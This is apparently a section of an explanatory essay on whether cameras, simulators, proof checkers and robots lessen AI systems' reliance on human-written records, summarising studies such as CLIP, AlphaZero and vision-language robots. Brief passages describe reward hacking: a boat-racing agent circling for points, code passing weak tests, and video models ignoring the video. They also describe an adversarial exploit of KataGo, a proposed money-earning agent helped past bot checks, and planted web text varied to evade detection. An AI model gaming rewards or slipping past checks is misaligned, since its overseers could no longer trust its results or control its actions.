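A careful reader can sometimes detect planted text from the records alone, for example when ten new websites use the same wording. A model given the same pages and their publication dates could learn to look for such signs. But someone who knows about the checks can vary the wording and spread the pages over several years. If someone plants pages claiming that a herb cures snakebite, a nurse whose patients have tried it may know that it doesn't work, however many pages there are.

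## Whether perception, action and automatic checking reduce the dependence

If the prediction claim is right, a system should fail less when it has its own independent channel, as the nurse does. Many systems now have something like one, such as a camera, a game simulator, a proof checker or a robot arm.

### Photographs with captions

OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million examples to match pictures with captions. Earlier image classifiers had mostly learned from ImageNet, a collection of photographs that people had sorted into categories. On new photographs collected in nearly the same way, the accuracy of those classifiers fell by about 12 percentage points, while CLIP's fell by 6. CLIP also did better on sketches and on objects in odd positions. Since CLIP was trained on captions and the others on category labels, language looked like a possible cause of the difference.

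Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested this using a measure called effective robustness:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on ImageNet and acc₂ its accuracy on the altered pictures. β gives the accuracy that ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same acc₁ reach on the altered pictures. If classifiers that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on the new photographs, a model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 6 points.

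The team found the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs on the website Flickr. Models trained on this text were no more robust than models trained on the category labels of the same photographs. The team then used 15 million other Flickr photographs, which do produce robust models, to compare ordinary CLIP training with a method that hardly uses language. That method starts from a model trained on the pictures alone, then fine-tunes it on the 11% of pictures whose captions contain the name of exactly one category.

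| Training | Accuracy on ImageNet | Average on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures with captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP is robust because its training pictures were varied. Captions helped indirectly, because developers can collect captioned pictures without paying anyone to sort them. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the cause an open question.

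If Fang's team is right, CLIP's results support the rarity explanation more than the prediction claim. The older classifiers also received pixels, so CLIP had no new perceptual channel. Its training data included more kinds of pictures, which made the altered ones less unusual.

The captions are human-made structure, and they often contain little information about what a picture shows. One photograph of a payphone is titled "A Phone Call at Night". Models scored 31.5% on ImageNet when trained on the full Flickr text and 50.5% when trained on formulaic captions such as "a photo of a payphone".

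### Learning words from pictures

Pictures might still help a model learn what words mean. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) trained small models on datasets of 4,300 to 2.1 million captioned pictures in *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*. Some models received only the captions, some received the pictures with full captions, and others received the pictures with each caption's words as separate labels.

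With little data, models trained on pictures and separate words did better than models trained on captions alone at judging which words are related and at predicting features, such as that apples are edible. By 50 million tokens, the text-only models had caught up or moved ahead. They were also better at telling synonyms from opposites. Training on both pictures and full captions brought little or no benefit over captions alone, so the models were not combining the two sources well. The comparison may understate what pictures can add, because captions describe visible things more than most writing does. *Language with Vision* (2022) also found that pictures improved word embeddings trained on small collections of text.

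In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared larger text-only models with versions trained further on pictures. The versions trained on pictures often did better on written questions that depend on knowing, for example, that a cat is an animal. But the two groups did not differ significantly in their knowledge of such categories. The extra training seems to have helped the models use what they had already learned from text.

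Children learn from what happens to be in front of them, without captions. Researchers have tried to imitate this by training a model on about 60 hours of video and speech recorded by a camera on one child's head. The model matched words to pictures well for 22 categories from the child's own video and with modest success for 64 categories in new pictures. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) repeated the training separately for three children and found that all three sets of recordings supported word learning, which suggests that a few dozen hours of ordinary experience are enough to link some words to things.

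This approach has not scaled well so far. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (October 2026) reported that more video helped far more when the model's image-processing part had already trained on large amounts of internet data than when it had trained only on children's video. *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) also notes that present models need huge curated datasets, and cites accuracies of 24% to 52% on questions about footage from wearable cameras.

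Internet photographs are more numerous than frames of children's video and also easier to learn from. The photographer has usually pointed the camera at one thing, centred it and thrown away the blurred attempts. Some of what a model gains from these photographs may come from those choices, which are human-made structure even if nobody wrote a caption.

### How a link between word and scene forms

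Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, looked inside models for the link between words and what they refer to. They began with transcripts of conversations with children, which include notes on what was happening. They gave every word two unrelated tokens, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model started with no connection between "book" in a note and "book" in speech.

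In a typical test, the note said that a child had asked for a new book, and the child then said "I love this". The researchers compared the probability of the spoken word "book" with its probability when the note mentioned a toy instead:

gain = log( P(word | matching note) / P(word | other note) )

If the probabilities were 0.2 and 0.01, the gain would be log 20, or about 3. The average gain over 100 nouns rose during training. At first it was larger for words whose two tokens often appeared near each other in the training text, but this relationship weakened while the gain kept growing, so co-occurrence cannot fully explain it. An older type of network, which has to compress all its earlier input into a fixed-size summary, hardly learned the link.

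The link depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current position. These heads, in the middle layers, carried information from the token in the note to the position where the model was about to predict the spoken word. When the researchers switched them off, the model's average surprisal (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct word) rose from 4.77 to 5.62. Switching off the same number of other heads left it at 4.76.

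The "scene" in this experiment was text written by a person, and Wu and colleagues accept that the result can be read as one symbol becoming bound to another. They therefore repeated the experiment with photographs and conversations about them, using an image-processing model that had never been trained on text. They created a mismatch by replacing the object in the photograph. The effect was smaller, but the same kind of heads appeared, and switching them off was again harmful.

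This is sensorimotor grounding in the narrow sense of an internal link between a word and visual input. It also partly meets Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions for referential grounding, since the heads carry information about an object and training strengthened them because that information was useful. But the information was useful for predicting what people said about the picture. If everyone in the training conversations had called adders grass snakes, the same heads would have linked pictures of adders to the wrong name.

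### When the picture and the text disagree

A camera helps only if the system pays attention to it. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models a blurred picture of a marker on a ruler, along with a sentence stating a slightly different position. If the errors of both sources follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average in which the picture has the weight:

w = (1/σ₁²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

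σ₁ is the typical error from reading the picture and σ₂ the typical error of the sentence. If these are 0.02 and 0.04, the picture should have a weight of 0.8. All six models gave the picture more weight when it was more reliable, but they adjusted by less than they should have. Depending on the model, between 39% and 78% of answers simply repeated the middle of the range stated in the sentence.

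Text did not always override perception. When shown an object in the wrong colour, such as a purple banana, the models reported the colour in the picture 64% to 79% of the time. Naming the object in the question made them 4 to 9 percentage points less likely to do so. Sound had less influence in a study that Xie and Alanwar cite. When the voice and the words conflicted, as when a young voice said "I am an elderly adult", twelve audio models followed the words 64% of the time. These were mostly small models, and stronger ones may weigh the evidence better.

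Pictures can therefore help most where records are missing or out of date. A camera on a ward can show that a snakebite patient's eyelids are drooping even if nobody has described that snake's venom. The model still has to recognise drooping eyelids, which it probably learned to do from captioned photographs, and give the picture more weight than a textbook that predicts something else. The camera also doesn't show why a hospital recorded more bites this year. Pictures from the web give less protection against manipulation, because people can fake or mislabel a photograph as easily as they can publish a false page.

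### Orbits without descriptions

Captions and conversations complicate all the experiments with pictures. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) avoided both in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by training a model on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions in new systems.

To find out whether the model had learned about gravity as well as paths, the researchers trained it further on examples of the force on a planet, then searched for a short formula that matched its answers. The correct formula is:

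F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five sets of solar systems, and all of them were nonsense. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The same search recovered the correct law from a comparison model that had received the masses, positions and velocities directly.

The comparison is not quite fair, because a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so its positions give far more information about its acceleration than about the force on it. But that does not readily explain why three of the five formulas left out distance.

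Similarly, when Vafa and colleagues trained an Othello model further to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right. Li and colleagues had shown that an Othello model keeps a record of the board and uses it. The later result suggests that such a record may contain only what the model needs to predict the next move.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure with gravity partly to how the model received its data. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so neighbouring positions were as unrelated as distant ones at the start of training. Liu's team used ordinary coordinates instead. They also added noise to the positions during training so that small errors would not build up, and varied how much of the past the model could use.

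Newton's laws need only the last two positions. For a short interval Δt:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

A model restricted to two positions represented the gravitational force accurately inside the network, and a linear probe could read it with an R² of about 0.999. A model that received 100 positions represented the force less precisely, with an R² of about 0.9, but captured the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly. Its method was closer to that of Johannes Kepler, who described planetary orbits as ellipses before Isaac Newton explained them. It also predicted positions better, because fitting a curve to many points averages out the noise.

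The model that predicted best was therefore not the one that best represented the force. If a collision knocked a planet onto a new path, the model that fits ellipses would rely mostly on positions from the old path, while the model that uses forces would need only two positions from the new one. Liu and colleagues expect such a difference but did not test for it. They chose the two-position limit knowing what Newton had found, so their model did not discover the law unaided. Their data were also simpler, since every orbit was around a sun of the same mass.

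Measurements remove the errors and gaps that writers introduce. However, they do not ensure that a system learns what it would need if conditions changed, because training to predict the next measurement rewards any pattern that predicts it, including a shortcut.

### Self-play

A program that acts can create the evidence it lacks. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from the rules alone, without any games played by people. At each turn, a neural network estimates how good each move is and forecasts the result. A search then tries out possible continuations and produces better estimates. When the game ends, the program adjusts the network to reduce:

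(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

v is the forecast and z the actual result, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. p(a) is the probability the network gave to move a, and π(a) is the probability after the search. If the network forecast 0.4 in a game that it went on to lose, the first term is 1.96, and the correction lowers the forecast for similar positions. The second term trains the network to propose straight away the moves that the search preferred.

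A mistaken opening book can't mislead a program like AlphaZero, and the program can find good moves that nobody has written about. But it still depends on people for the rules. If a Go federation changed how it counts territory, AlphaZero would keep playing by the old rules until somebody updated its simulator.

Programs trained by self-play can also fail in situations they rarely meet. In work published in 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and their colleagues trained an opponent to look for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly through self-play. The opponent won more than 97% of its games, usually by surrounding a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo wrongly treated as safe. One of the researchers, a strong amateur, learned to win the same way without a computer. We would expect this weakness if KataGo had rarely met such positions in self-play, and reliance on human records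 can't explain it.

### Tests and proof checkers

Developers can train language models in a similar way on tasks with answers that a program can check. The model writes several answers to a problem, and the checker runs the code or verifies each step of the proof. In one common method, an answer's score is its reward minus the average reward for that problem:

score = r − (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n

If two of eight answers are correct, and a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer then scores 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

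Training with an automatic checker usually begins with a model that has already learned from human text, partly because a program that produced random symbols would practically never write a valid proof and so could not learn from the checker. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from about 100,000 human-written proofs before it generated around 100 million more with a proof checker.

A proof checker protects a model from errors in textbooks and from planted proofs, and it can check proofs of theorems that nobody has proved before. But it only verifies that a proof establishes a given formal statement. Someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

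Tests of computer code are weaker checks because they cover only some cases. Suppose the tests for a leap-year program use 2023 and 2024. A program that calls every year divisible by four a leap year passes both but is wrong about 1900. A model may also learn to satisfy a reward in a way its designers did not want. In a boat-racing game that OpenAI described in 2016, a program learned to go in circles hitting the same targets, which earned more points than finishing the race. The score came directly from the game, but it was still a proxy for racing well.

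Automatic checking can even reduce a model's use of perception. Xie and Alanwar cite a finding about models that answer questions about videos. When developers rewarded only correct answers, the models stopped using the video, unless the developers penalized this early enough.

### Robots

Robots seem closest to what Harnad asked for, since they can see objects and pick them up. Many now run on vision-language models that developers have adapted to output movements. In one study, moderate changes to the camera angle or the robot's starting position reduced success on standard tasks from 95% to below 30%.

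In 2026, Xie and Alanwar tested two such systems in simulation by giving them instructions that did not match the usual task. Some scenes allowed ten different tasks, so that in training only the instruction had identified the right one. In others, the arrangement of objects had always given the task away. The table shows how often each system carried out the new instruction:

| System | Only the instruction identified the task | The arrangement also identified it |
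|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97% | 0–1% |
| π0.5 | 97% | 28% |

OpenVLA-OFT nearly always did the task that usually went with the arrangement, even when the instruction named another object in view. π0.5 did the usual task 30% of the time and completed neither the usual task nor the instructed one 42% of the time. Both systems could follow instructions but mostly didn't when training had not required it.

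The researchers tried to produce the same shortcut by adding a coloured square that identified the task to every training picture. The robot system did not rely on the square and still followed 92% of conflicting instructions. Xie and Alanwar suggest that it already had a working way to identify the task, so it did not need to learn another.

The systems in this experiment had cameras and arms, but their feedback came from recorded demonstrations that they learned to imitate. A robot gets useful feedback from dropping a cup only if its training penalizes the drop. V-JEPA 2, which has no language model at its core, relied less on descriptions. It learned from over a million hours of video and less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot recordings, then picked up and placed objects in two laboratories without further training. It succeeded 65% to 80% of the time, depending on the object.

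### The case for learning from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that training on human data is reaching its limits, because a system that imitates people can't easily go beyond what people know, and the best human material is running out. They want agents that act over months or years and learn from the results. For example, a health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep. They contrast this with the usual method, in which a person rates an answer before anyone has tried it. If the rater fails to see why an unusual idea is good, the system learns to avoid it.

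These systems still start from human text, as AlphaProof did, but this objection is weaker than it seems because the nurse started from textbooks too. The prediction claim depends on whether later experience can correct what a system learned from records. The scoring rule above suggests that it cannot if the records lead a model to try the same wrong treatment every time, because all its attempts then get the same reward and the rewards provide no signal for changing the model.

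The other objection is that people choose the rewards. If they use heart rate as a measure of health, a system could lower a patient's heart rate with a drug that makes the patient worse. Silver and Sutton propose combining many measurements and adjusting the combination according to users' feedback, which makes a single bad measure less dangerous but again relies on human judgement. Still, choosing what to measure does not supply the answer. A doctor who decides that survival is the goal must still find out which antivenom will achieve it, which is far slower and riskier than trying moves in a game.

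### Whether a body is necessary

None of this shows that a system needs a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as motivation, predictive ability, an understanding of causes and learning from experience. They think language models show that prediction needs no grounding. In their view the other three need it, because a system cannot tell good states from bad ones, or causes from coincidences, without feedback from something outside its symbols. But software can provide that feedback, as chess and Go programs show.

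One proposed example is an agent that has to earn money online. It could sell data processing and small programs, compare the returns and expand whatever works, while a cooperative person carries out transfers and gets it past checks for bots. The agent would have an independent way to answer some questions, since whether a payment arrives doesn't depend on what anyone has written about the market.

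The argument depends heavily on its definition of intelligence. Ma and Narayanan concede that physical intuition may require a body, but leave it out of their list. They also count human ratings as a form of grounding, although a model trained on ratings can learn the raters' mistakes.

For the prediction claim, what a channel provides information about matters more than whether it involves a body. The online agent would learn about a new viper only from what people wrote, while an automatic blood test could detect the viper's venom on the day of the first bite, even though the test has no body in any interesting sense.
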